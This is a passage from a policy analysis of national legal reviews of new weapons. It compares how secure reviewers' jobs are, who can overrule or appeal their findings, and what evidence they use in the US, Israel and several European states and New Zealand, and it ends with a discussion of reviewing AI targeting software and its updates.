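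Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a rule on future removals, and Congress put it in the Army statute, which is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 10*. If a judge advocate general is removed before the four-year term ends, the Secretary of Defense must notify the two Armed Services Committees and state the reason within five days after the removal takes effect. Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) quotes a former judge advocate who feared that the department would cite only a generic reason. The armed forces often explain the dismissal of senior officers with some version of "loss of trust and confidence".

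### What changed in 2026

On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered each service to review how it divides work between its judge advocates and its general counsel, the service's senior civilian lawyer. The department issued the order as a memo, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support* (2026), under its new secondary name, the Department of War. The memo recommends giving the law of armed conflict to the judge advocates and acquisition and procurement to the general counsels. It doesn't mention weapons reviews, which could fall to either group because they apply the law of armed conflict to a procurement.

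If a service gave the reviews to its general counsel, the office that advises on the contract for a missile would also decide whether the missile is lawful. If it left them with the judge advocates, the reviewers would keep some distance from the contract but might hear about projects later. The services can depart from the recommended split, and they had six months to carry out their plans. The department declined to describe what the services had proposed.

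The memo tells the services to preserve the judge advocates' statutory independence, and it puts every lawyer's professional work and performance ratings under either the general counsel or the judge advocate general. A programme manager therefore shouldn't be able to lower the rating of the lawyer who reviews the programme. But under the memo, a judge advocate general needs a recommendation from the service's secretary, whose department buys the weapons, to be considered for three-star rank.

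In May Hegseth ordered a second, open-ended review of the whole military legal system. A panel under the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, will run it and report to Hegseth, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) reports that the year before, Hegseth had disbanded a 13-member independent panel that examined military justice and reported to Congress. The new panel may have started slowly, since Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026) lists a department article from 4 November whose title still calls a review of the system "forthcoming".

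Military lawyers have also become scarcer. Defense One reported that the administration had approved temporarily assigning more than 600 of them to the Justice Department as immigration judges. A bipartisan proposal would have Congress's audit office examine how such assignments affect readiness and morale, according to *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026). Weapons review is a small speciality, so losing even a few experienced people could slow reviews, though there is no public information on whether any of the 600 did this work.

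No public evidence shows that any of these events changed a weapons review. The reported disputes are about military operations. Executive Functions, for example, cites reports that senior officials overruled the top lawyer of Southern Command, who had raised legal concerns about strikes on alleged drug boats. The lawyers who review weapons have probably noticed some of this. But outsiders couldn't tell if a lawyer had softened an opinion, so the lack of evidence is little reassurance.

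A directive quoted in Executive Functions could affect weapons reviews without anyone being dismissed. It bars executive-branch employees from presenting, as the position of the United States, a reading of the law that contradicts the President's or the attorney general's, unless one of them authorises it. If the President decided that a treaty did not restrict a certain weapon, a reviewing lawyer, even one with a secure job, would presumably have to accept that.

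### A stricter notice rule, and what it was worth

The removal rule for judge advocates general is too new to have much of a record. A stricter rule already applied to inspectors general, who investigate fraud, waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. Their experience is a good test of whether a duty to give notice and reasons can protect an official, although they don't decide whether weapons are lawful.

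Under the Inspector General Act, the President must tell Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general. In his first term, Trump dismissed some inspectors general with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. Congress therefore amended the Act in 2022 to require a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime recounts. Congress already knew about the problem of generic reasons when it wrote the rule for judge advocates general three years later, but it required only "a statement of the reason", and only after the officer had gone.

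On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed the inspectors general of many agencies in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* puts the number at 17. The White House gave Congress neither notice nor reasons. The agencies cut off the inspectors' access to buildings and computers. Eight of the inspectors, including Robert Storch of the Defence Department, sued in February.

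On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, but refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired. Even if she had, the President could have given proper notice and removed them all again 30 days later. To get their jobs back, the inspectors had to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm".

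This reasoning is hard to fault, and it shows how weak the rule is. The Act set out how the President could remove an inspector general but didn't limit the reasons, and a court can't restore more job security than the Act provided. The rule for judge advocates general would help a dismissed officer even less, because it doesn't delay the removal at all.

Reyes left open whether the inspectors could get other remedies, such as back pay, and whether the Act was constitutional. She paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court held that the President could dismiss the commissioner (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Jones Day (2026) reads the decision as ending protection from presidential removal for the top officers of executive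 agencies, but not as directly settling the position of lower-ranking officers or civil servants.

In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. As of July 22, almost 18 months after the email, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still recorded no relief for the inspectors.

Thirty days' notice would have given Congress time to hold a hearing or put pressure on the White House while the inspectors were still in office, a possible benefit that the lawsuit couldn't test. It depends on Congress wanting to use the time. Members still seem to think notice is worthwhile. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes proposals in both chambers to extend the five-day rule to other senior generals and admirals. The Senate version would add a more detailed report within 30 days.

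### Israel's Military Advocate General

Israel claims more independence for its senior military lawyer than the United States does. The Military Advocate General is a general in the Israeli army, but on legal questions the army treats the office as outside the ordinary chain of command and subject only to the law. The Chief of the General Staff can't order the Advocate General to reach a particular legal conclusion.

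The appointment rule protects independence less. The defence minister appoints the Advocate General on the recommendation of the Chief of the General Staff, so the two people most likely to want a favourable opinion choose who will write it. There is no confirmation vote like the US Senate's.

Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi resigned from the post at the end of October 2025 after admitting that she had approved leaking a video that appeared to show soldiers abusing a Palestinian detainee at the Sde Teiman detention facility. Defence Minister Israel Katz had already said she would not return. He then chose Itay Offir, a former legal adviser to the defence ministry, to succeed her.

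This case is a poor test of whether a minister could remove an Advocate General for unwelcome advice, because Tomer-Yerushalmi had admitted to serious misconduct and no weapon was at issue. But the protection covers the Advocate General's legal judgement while in office, not the choice of a successor. Katz could fill the vacancy with a lawyer he already trusted, and a minister who had forced out an Advocate General for worse reasons could do the same.

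### Which protections held?

None of the American protections, including the four-year term, the ban on interference and the duty to give notice, kept a dismissed judge advocate general or inspector general in office. Their successors still needed the Senate's consent, but the Senate made little use of this check.

Laws that limit the reasons for dismissal have protected officials better. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor with outstanding performance ratings, without giving her a reason. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge ruled that this violated the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. He reinstated her retroactively and ordered back pay up to 20 December, when she had accepted another job. Comey didn't return to her cases, so the remedy helped her more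 than it helped the independence of the office. But having to pay for unlawful dismissals may make a government more cautious about them.

A civilian lawyer who reviews weapons might have similar protection, but an officer wouldn't. This is a reason to have at least one career civilian sign each review, though it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Slaughter may lead the government to challenge civil-service protections too, and a department can change the kind of post it offers. Executive Functions reports that most of the career deputies to the Defence Department's general counsel have left, and that political appointees, who are easy to dismiss, have replaced at least some of them.

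If a state wants its weapons reviewers to be able to refuse a minister, it would do better to list the permitted grounds for dismissal, have someone outside the ministry decide whether those grounds apply, and keep the reviewer in post until that decision is made.

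## Who can overrule a review, and who can appeal?

Even when a reviewer's job is secure, the army can still buy a weapon the reviewer has refused if someone else can overrule the refusal. How easily that happens depends on the legal force of the finding. In the nine systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, findings range from advice that a general may ignore to refusals that nobody may reverse. The table lists the systems as they stood in 2017, roughly from the weakest findings to the strongest.

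| State | Force of the finding | Who can set it aside | The buyer's way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Advisory | Chief of Defence | New review if relevant information emerges |
| Norway | Advisory | Chief of Defence, defence minister or government | Reassessment if circumstances change significantly |
| Sweden | Formal approval or non-approval, not legally binding | The agency that asked, or the government | Appeal to the government |
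| United Kingdom | Formal written legal advice | Not stated | Not stated |
| Netherlands | Advice until the minister decides, then binding on the armed forces | Defence minister | No formal appeal, but the commission can review an opinion on request |
| Germany | Binding unless overruled | Not stated | Not stated |
| United States | Legal opinion; the department may not acquire a weapon that fails its legal requirements | No one named | New review after a modification |
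| Switzerland | Purchase requires a positive finding | Not stated | Possible second review once the ministry has chosen a model |
| New Zealand | Binding | Nobody | None |

This order has little to do with how independent the reviewers are on paper. Sweden's constitution protects the Delegation's decisions from the government, but they aren't binding. New Zealand's Director of Defence Legal Services works for the force that wants the weapon, yet that force may not develop, buy or use any weapon that fails the Director's review. A department may find it easier to accept a veto from a lawyer it employs than from a committee it doesn't control. If so, states may have to accept a less independent reviewer to get one with some power, though nine countries are too few to show this.

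Belgian chiefs of defence usually follow advisory findings, and in Norway such findings carry significant weight in practice. When a Norwegian acquisition goes to the ministry for approval, the papers must also show that someone has assessed it under international law, but the minister can't tell from this what the reviewers concluded.

The main difference between the German rule and an advisory one is that the German assessment stands until someone overrules it, and that person is then responsible for the decision. A Belgian general can simply decline to follow the advice. The German rule has limited reach, however, because by the German account legal reasons alone settle only a small number of cases, such as a weapon under an absolute ban. In most cases the reviewers supply criteria for a purchasing decision that also depends on politics, military need and cost.

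Under Switzerland's rule, the final decision to buy a weapon requires a positive finding from the lawyers. The advantage is that a programme can't go ahead simply because they haven't responded. But the lawyers can also stop a weapon by being slow, even if the only reason is a heavy workload.

### Who settles a disagreement between American lawyers?

The US services' rules are much clearer about who writes a legal opinion than about what happens when another lawyer disagrees with it. Under the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), proposed purchases go to the National Security Law Division in the judge advocate general's office, or to another office the judge advocate general designates.

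The Navy's judge advocate general reviews its weapons under the Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5000.2G* (2022). Programme managers must consult the lawyers before signing a development contract and obtain a formal review before the first production contract. The same instruction has a procedure for disagreements about testing. Participants log them, and any that they can't settle within 90 days should go to a higher Navy forum. The paragraphs on requesting a legal review include no similar procedure for escalating disagreements.

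The U.S. Air Force instruction *The Law of War* (2018) divides weapons reviews between two offices. The judge advocate general's operations and international law directorate reviews ordinary weapons. The general counsel's office reviews those in special access programmes, which are secret projects with tighter security than their classification normally requires, and coordinates with the directorate "as appropriate". The instruction does not specify who decides if the two offices disagree. It also provides that another service's review does not bind the Air Force, so Air Force lawyers could approve a missile that Navy lawyers had rejected.

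The Air Force gives the commander of its Office of Special Investigations the final say on legal reviews of the cyber tools the office develops for its missions. The office's own lawyer reviews the tools and the commander then approves the review, so the head of the organisation that wants a tool can reject the lawyer's opinion of it.

The General Counsel is the closest thing the U.S. Department of Defense has to a department-wide referee for weapons reviews. In its answers to the questionnaire for Boulanin and Verbruggen's study, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) quoted a directive that makes the General Counsel its chief legal officer, who guides and coordinates "significant legal issues" in weapons reviews. A serious dispute between services would probably go to the General Counsel. But guiding and coordinating do not amount to deciding, and the department's answers mention no case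 in which the General Counsel reversed a review.

Each service also has its own general counsel. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §7019*, the Army's is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and whose functions the Secretary of the Army prescribes. The Secretary could therefore have the general counsel decide disputed reviews without asking Congress. The ban on interfering with the judge advocate general's advice would presumably still let that officer tell the Secretary that the general counsel was wrong, but it would not make the officer's view prevail. Executive-branch employees, including all these lawyers, may not contradict the attorney general's or the President's reading of the law.

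### Appeals for the buyer

Sweden has the only formal appeal among the nine. If the Delegation does not approve a weapon, it must first encourage the agency that submitted it to change the design or limit its use. The agency can also appeal to the government.

An agency would probably appeal for political reasons, since the decision isn't binding. Swedes can request unclassified official documents, including the Delegation's decisions, and an agency that bought a missile after a formal non-approval would have to explain itself if the decision became public. A government ruling in its favour would help it defend the purchase. An appeal also benefits the public by making ministers take responsibility for a purchase that lawyers opposed. But the same ministers decide defence policy and may want the missile as much as the agency does. Boulanin and Verbruggen report no example of an appeal, so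 it is unclear how the government would treat one.

The Dutch have no formal appeal and rarely seem to need one, because a service warned early of a refusal can withdraw its request or submit a different weapon or type of ammunition. This saves time and probably gets rid of some bad weapons faster than a formal refusal would, but a later reader may never learn what was wrong with the first weapon.

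The Dutch commission or its working group can review an earlier opinion on its own initiative or on request, and some opinions set a date for another review. In 2015, such a review led to extensive changes to one opinion. It is not public whether those changes made the opinion stricter or more lenient.

None of the nine systems lets a reviewer appeal a decision they opposed. The reviewer can only persuade others to reopen the case. In Belgium, new information requires a new review, and the head of the ministry's legal department may also order one. Norway's committee can start an assessment without a request. These rules are useful if the facts change, but they don't help a reviewer who thinks colleagues misjudged the facts they already had.

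A soldier who has to use the weapon cannot appeal its approval either. The Air Force requires its personnel to report suspected violations of the law of war, and they can bypass their commander if the commander seems to be involved. Those reports go to the operations and international law directorate, which also reviews ordinary weapons. The reports are a good way for reviewers to learn that a weapon they approved is hitting the wrong things, but the reviewers have to recognise their own mistake, and a report comes only after a possible violation.

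Soldiers have sometimes made their own judgement about whether to use a weapon. During the First World War, the US Army's judge advocate general's office found a new armour-piercing bullet lawful. According to an official history that the Defence Department quotes, pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if captured.

In Sweden and New Zealand, outsiders can ask to see documents, and Sweden has said that the public should be able to ask for a review. Neither kind of request lets anyone contest an approval.

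If only the buyer can appeal, even an honest appeal body will mostly correct unjustified refusals, because it will hear about few unjustified approvals. The people most likely to suffer from a wrong approval are civilians in another country, who will not know that a review took place. There is still a reasonable case for reserving appeals to the buyer, which has the complete file and the security clearances and loses something definite when the reviewers refuse. An approval is also less final than a refusal, because commanders must still obey the law each time they use the weapon.

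### Recorded dissent in Belgium

The advice to Belgium's Chief of Defence records any disagreement within the commission. A dissenting doctor or lawyer can't stop the purchase, but can make sure the Chief of Defence knows of the objection before deciding.

It is worth telling the general in writing when members of a review body disagree. This costs nothing, causes no delay and needs no new institution. A general who has read that a type of ammunition may cause unnecessary suffering can't claim later that nobody raised the problem. The members may also bargain differently if they know that the general will hear about a disagreement.

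A dissent is a weak substitute for an appeal, because it goes to the person about to make the decision and to hardly anyone else. The commission's documents aren't classified, but the ministry restricts them to people who need to know, so a dissent would have its main effect after an accident, if an investigator obtained the file. The rule can also help supporters of the weapon. If the programme's own experts take part in the decision and object to a refusal, their reasons also reach the Chief of Defence, giving a chief who wants the weapon a ready-made case for buying it.

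Recording dissent would make more difference in the Netherlands, where consensus decisions can hide disagreement. In either country, it would be more effective if someone outside the ministry, with clearance to read the record, received a copy.

### A refused munition in five countries

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The drone's software picks out vehicles, but in trials it mistakes one civilian lorry in ten for a military one. The reviewer refuses to approve the weapon because troops can't reliably direct it at military targets.

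Not every reviewer would refuse a drone that is safe only in an empty desert. German reviewers ask whether the forces could use a weapon lawfully in a sufficiently broad range of realistic situations, so they might reject the drone. American reviewers ask whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and generally leave targeting questions to be settled in each operation. Some of them would approve the drone and tell commanders to keep it away from roads. This section assumes that all five reviewers refuse.

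In Sweden, the Delegation issues a non-approval and encourages the materiel agency to improve the software or limit where troops may use the drone. The agency can make these changes or appeal to the government, which can decide in its favour. Because the non-approval isn't legally binding, the agency could in principle buy the drone without appealing. A journalist could request the decision, but the authorities would probably classify the error rate, and possibly the whole document.

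The German Steering Group's assessment would bind the ministry and the armed forces unless someone overruled it. The group works under a regulation that resembles a military order, so the person who could overrule it is presumably at the top of the ministry. The equipment directorate would have to argue for the drone there, against a written legal assessment. Officials decide case by case who may see a review, so the public might learn of the dispute only if someone leaked it.

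New Zealand's Director would stop the purchase. The acquisition team could not appeal, and the Chief of Defence Force could not approve the drone anyway under the existing framework. The chief could presumably change the orders that give the Director this authority, but that would be a drastic step for one drone and hard to do quietly. A member of the public could request the review under the Official Information Act, though New Zealand keeps its records mainly for internal use.

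The Dutch case would probably end without a refusal. The working group would warn the army, which could withdraw the drone and return with better software or another model. If the army persisted, the group would need consensus to recommend rejection, and so would the commission, on which the materiel director sits. The defence minister would then decide. Government employees may see an opinion only if they need to, and people outside government would most likely hear nothing.

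In the United States, the Army's programme office could ask the judge advocate general to reconsider the opinion, since the division's lawyers write it on that officer's behalf. It could also go to the general counsel of the Army or of the department. No published rule requires any of them to consider the request. Another service could order its own review of the same drone and reach the opposite result. Because the drone is an autonomous weapon, it might also need approval from senior officials, though the department can waive that step. The review would be classified, but if the United States later exported the drone, it could share some information from the review with the buyer. A foreign government might therefore know more about the dispute than American voters do.

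In all five countries, the easiest way to get around a refusal is to change the weapon or its planned use. A review should lead to better software, such as software that misidentifies only one lorry in a thousand. But a programme office can also rewrite the planned use without changing the software, promising to fly the drone only over a front line with no civilian traffic. The reviewer may then have to approve it. The reviewer can't control whether soldiers keep that promise two years later, and in the United States the reviewing lawyer can't impose the restriction alone.

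### The counter-drone memo of 2026

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the American use of systems that detect, jam or shoot down drones. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a target for legal reviews of these weapons, generally ten days after the lawyers receive the necessary information. In 2017 the department had no fast track for legal reviews. The Dutch have one for urgent needs, but the service must justify the urgency, whereas Hegseth's target applies to the whole class of weapon.

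According to ExecutiveGov, equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. This sensibly leaves the lawyers more time for systems that could hurt someone. They also have some protection because the ten-day clock doesn't start until the file is complete. That protection depends largely on who decides the file is complete, which the announcement doesn't specify.

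The memo's other rules concern approvals in general. Anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body that leads the department's counter-drone work. Each obstacle to approval must have someone responsible for it, a deadline and an escalation path. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Where tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will give interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues. It is unclear whether a negative legal review itself counts as a rejection under these rules, or only an official's decision based on it.

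Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. The rules require officials to treat it as an operational risk, and commanders should weigh it alongside the risk of using the system. Army Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, the task force's spokesman, made the same argument to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, and said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". If a drone carrying explosives reaches a barracks while a working jammer is held in a warehouse until someone signs for its use, people will have died because of the delay, and no one will list the lawyer's caution among the causes.

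The threat Hegseth cites is real. Growing numbers of drones have flown over American bases without permission, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. In January 2026, eight months before the memo, the DoD Office of Inspector General raised the protection of the department's sites with the services and the task force in *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

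Some military lawyers also think reviews are too slow. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe an exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognised them. The fix was a software update, which an army may need within hours. Under Army rules, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or effects invalidates the old legal opinion, and the same headquarters division must write a new one. McKee and Colclough call this a single point of failure.

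McKee and Colclough propose that lawyers in the field make preliminary reviews, that headquarters delegate some kinds of review to commanders and legal staff in the theatre of war, and that a board fast-track urgent cases. The board would save time without changing who has the final say. The preliminary reviews would do the same in peacetime, when headquarters would still give the final approval, but lower levels could approve more during named combat operations. That change and the delegation to theatre commanders would both bring the decision closer to the people who need the weapon that week. An adviser on a commander's own staff may find it harder to refuse than a lawyer in Washington would.

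The objection to Hegseth's memo is that it pressures reviewers only towards approval. An official who refuses approval must sign an explanation, and one who doesn't respond may be reported to Hegseth's office. The memo places no equivalent duty on an official who approves too quickly. The explanations go to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles* reports that the memo also gives this task force a role in legal reviews. The lawyers will also remember that Hegseth dismissed two judge advocates general and then said he did not want roadblocks.

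Part of this objection is overstated. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or endanger the public, and a ten-day review of a jammer may be adequate, because a device that disables a drone raises fewer questions about unnecessary suffering than a new shell does. Signed reasons could also help a careful reviewer. A written objection is harder to dismiss than one made in a meeting, as the Belgian practice suggests, and the reviewer must have good grounds to write it. The American version is one-sided because only refusals need reasons, and those reasons go to someone with a stake in the outcome. A signed note with each quick approval, listing what the reviewer had no time to check, would take a few minutes and balance the record.

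Hegseth soon issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. In it, Hegseth instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. That label prejudges the decision, since a denial may have prevented a jammer from interfering with a passenger aircraft.

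The November correction deletes the September text's reference to a Deputy General Counsel who would provide legal help across the department's drone programmes and assist with a review before fielding. It also deletes the sentence on the fielding review. The services now send their completed legal reviews to the General Counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. A footnote lists no other change, so the ten-day target presumably stands. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the correction to Vincent.

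Under the new path, the reviews at least reach the department's chief lawyer, who could notice if one service approved a system that another had refused. But they first pass through a lawyer who advises the body responsible for speed. The reports on the memo don't make clear whether that lawyer may comment on a review or only forwards it.

The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) may provide an outside check on the results. The evaluation was announced in April, five months before the memo, and covers how the services follow the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. Its stated objective does not mention legal reviews.

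## Who decides what gets reviewed, and on what evidence?

Even a reviewer with a secure job and a binding veto can't stop a weapon they never hear about. In the nine systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, reviewers usually learn of a project from the people who want the weapon, who also supply much of the evidence. The table shows the arrangements in 2017.

| State | Who starts a review | What the reviewers work from | Who can read the result |
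|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | The person running the programme | The programme's information and the maker's technical description; the commission may run tests | Staff who need to know |
| Germany | Ministry directorates, through their representatives | A set list of documents; the group may ask for more expertise at any time | Officials decide case by case |
| Netherlands | The service that wants the weapon | The maker's specifications, checked at least against open sources; the commission may request tests | Government employees who need to know |
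| New Zealand | Not stated; the review begins once a new weapon is under consideration | Open and classified information; independent tests where appropriate | Defence Force staff; the public may ask |
| Norway | Military units, or the committee itself | Information from other defence bodies on request | Not stated |
| Sweden | The agency planning the purchase | The agency's documents; the Delegation may ask for more information | Anyone, if the documents are unclassified |
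| Switzerland | Not stated; the review begins when planners draft specifications | The maker's documents; the ministry runs tests if necessary | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | Not stated | Documents from the maker and the forces; the ministry may run its own tests | Not stated |
| United States | No department-wide rule | No general department-wide rule | Generally the office that wrote it; other department lawyers often see it |

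### Starting a review

In Belgium, whoever runs a programme must tell the head of the defence ministry's legal department about it as soon as possible and hand over all available information. Swedish agencies must also report their projects. These duties involve lawyers early, but they depend on the buyer to carry them out. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention no penalty for a manager who fails to report a project.

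Norway and Switzerland also check for a legal assessment before they approve a purchase. Such a check should catch a project that nobody reported, though by then the department may have spent years on it. Reporting and checking work best together, because reporting gives the lawyers time and the check gives managers a reason to report.

Norway's committee can start an assessment without a request, but this power is only useful if the committee knows what the forces are planning. The logistics organisation's seat on the committee helps here because its representative is likely to hear about purchases early, though the same seat looks like a weakness when members discuss a refusal. Norway's defence research institute must also tell the ministry, unprompted, about any international research programme it joins that might raise legal questions. That warning could come years before anyone wants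 to make a purchase.

A rule that buyers must notify a lawyer is hard to enforce when there are hundreds of buyers. Ukrainian military units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online market run by Brave1, a state programme for defence technology. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that products must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or markets them. Checking each product once, before it is listed, is much more realistic than expecting every unit at the front to notify a lawyer. But few details of the review are public, so it is hard to tell how thorough it is.

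### Deciding that something is not a weapon

The head of Belgium's legal department can keep an item from the review commission by deciding, after an in-depth examination, that it isn't a weapon, means or method of warfare. It is better for a lawyer to decide this than the programme's manager, but the lawyer decides alone, before the commission's doctor or technical adviser has seen the file, and Boulanin and Verbruggen describe no way for the commission to contest the decision. The manager may also have made the same decision earlier, without telling anyone, by assuming that a piece of software didn't need reporting.

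Norway has a similar exception. The papers for an acquisition needn't show a legal assessment if the matter obviously falls outside Article 36. Whoever prepares the papers presumably decides whether the exception applies.

The Dutch leave less room for such decisions because they apply no strict definition of a weapon and review any instrument intended to cause harm or damage, however slight. Germany decides case by case whether to review equipment with both civilian and military uses. Governments themselves set some exclusions. Britain exempts nuclear weapons from its reviews, and Germany holds that the Protocol's new rules cover only conventional weapons.

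### The buyer's evidence

Despite its formal protection, Sweden's Delegation relies on documents from the agency that requests the review. That agency must make sure that someone has done the relevant tests. If the results don't meet scientific standards or are hard to interpret, the Delegation may ask for more information, but Boulanin and Verbruggen don't mention any power to run or order tests. Its members may be able to spot a badly designed trial, but they are less likely to notice that the agency never tested a missile in the conditions where it fails.

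The Dutch commission is less protected but has more ways to get evidence. It never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. It may give weight to a foreign government's assessment if that government explains its reasoning or has a good record. Its trust in a manufacturer's technical data depends partly on past experience with the company. It can ask the service that wants the weapon, the manufacturer or a scientific institute to run specialist tests that it can't do itself. Of these, only the institute has no obvious interest in the result. But when the manufacturer runs a test, the commission sets the requirements, so the company can't choose only easy conditions.

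Belgium's commission may run its own tests where necessary and possible. It has also used research by the Royal Military Academy, where specialists fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and simulated the impact by computer. Those results meant the commission could recommend guidelines for users, including safe distances. Without them, it would have had to rely on the manufacturer's account of the injuries or give much vaguer advice.

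German reviewers normally receive a description of the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. Dutch reviewers usually leave reliability out of the legal review because the purchasing process already examines it closely. This is reasonable for a shell, since the army has its own reasons to avoid duds, which waste money and may endanger its soldiers. It is less reasonable for software that identifies targets, because if the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the people on the bus suffer most. Whether such software is lawful also depends largely on how often it makes such mistakes.

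The British Ministry of Defence may check a manufacturer's claims with tests that are independent of the company but not of the ministry. In New Zealand, the team developing or acquiring the weapon is largely responsible for testing it. The US Defense Department has no general rule on what information its reviewing lawyers must consider, though each service may set one. It does require data on how non-lethal weapons affect people, so a lawyer reviewing a stun device is more clearly entitled to evidence than one reviewing a missile.

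Few outsiders can check this evidence, because the reviews mostly stay inside the department. Some of this secrecy is justified. Dutch opinions, for example, may contain operational details and manufacturers' proprietary information. But secrecy also makes it harder for reviewers to learn from each other's mistakes. Norway's 2016 defence plan called for databases of reviews, and New Zealand began keeping an internal record only in the decade before 2017. A department could publish a short note for each review, naming who ran the tests and which version of the weapon they tested, without revealing the results.

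### Is targeting software a weapon?

AI targeting software finds, ranks or proposes targets for people or weapons but does not carry out strikes itself. Whether it gets a weapons review depends largely on definitions that officials wrote with other equipment in mind.

Germany reviews means of warfare as well as weapons, and defines a means as an object that directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities without being a weapon. A program that ranks hundreds of possible targets for an air force seems to fit that definition. It fits Norway's 2003 directive even better, because the directive requires a legal assessment of "systems that support the operative planning processes". The military might make that assessment itself, however, since the committee only assists with difficult matters. Belgium also reviews means of warfare, but its definition concerns putting people or equipment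 out of action, so whether it covers such a program is more open to dispute.

The US definitions that Boulanin and Verbruggen quote are narrower. The Army's 1979 definition limited a weapon system to the weapon and components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect", which software that recommends a target doesn't have. The Navy's 2011 definition also included components that a weapon needs in order to operate, but a missile can usually fly to its coordinates whether a person or a program suggested them. The Air Force's 2011 definition covered devices designed to kill, injure or damage. All three services have since issued new rules, so the wording may have changed.

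A sensible reason for a narrow definition is that lawyers would have little time to review missiles if they also had to review every map, radio and weather forecast that helps an army choose targets. The United States also requires its services to make legal advisers available at every level of command, so a lawyer may examine a proposed target even if nobody has reviewed the software used to propose it. But that lawyer sees one target at a time and probably won't know how often the software is wrong. Weapons reviewers could find this out before a war starts, when there is time to run trials.

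Goussac and Boulanin point out that Article 36 defines neither "new" nor "weapons, means and methods of warfare". They add that AI is usually a component of something else. A military may acquire it with a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that many systems share. With an upgrade or shared software, there may be no new weapons project to report.

### When the software changes

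Suppose reviewers approve a program that picks out military lorries in drone footage. Two months later the supplier retrains it on new images. It now finds more of the military lorries but also mistakes more farm lorries for them.

This comparison assumes that all the states treat the program as something they must review. Swiss lawyers would have to review it again, because Switzerland reviews any modification that alters a weapon's performance or intended use. Britain reviews weapons modified for a different use, but the use here is the same. Germany reviews significant modifications, so someone would have to decide whether the extra errors are significant. In the United States, whether a new review is needed also depends on the extent of the change. Belgium's commission must reconsider its advice when new information becomes available. The higher error rate would count, but only if someone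 measured it and told the commission.

A program can also become less accurate without any change to its code, for example if it relies on a list of military sites that nobody updates as barracks close and other people move in. Rules about modifications don't help here, because nobody has modified anything. The Dutch practice of setting a date for another review would work better, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

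Reviewing every update in full would be impractical. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary inquiry that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating the product and the military never receives a final version. As a workable compromise, the reviewers could approve a set of trials and a maximum error rate in advance. The supplier could then release any update that stayed within the limit, and the lawyers would see only those that didn't.

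Approving an error rate depends on good trials. In 2015 Boulanin wrote that nobody had yet found a reliable way to test the most complex autonomous systems, and that some states might lack the money or expertise to try. Eleven years later, he and Goussac still write that tests give only a partial picture of how machine-learning systems may fail. An approved error rate would therefore need an expiry date, and soldiers would need a way to report mistakes that the trials missed.

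### The revised American targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. Bloomberg News reviewed it for a report that NDTV republished.

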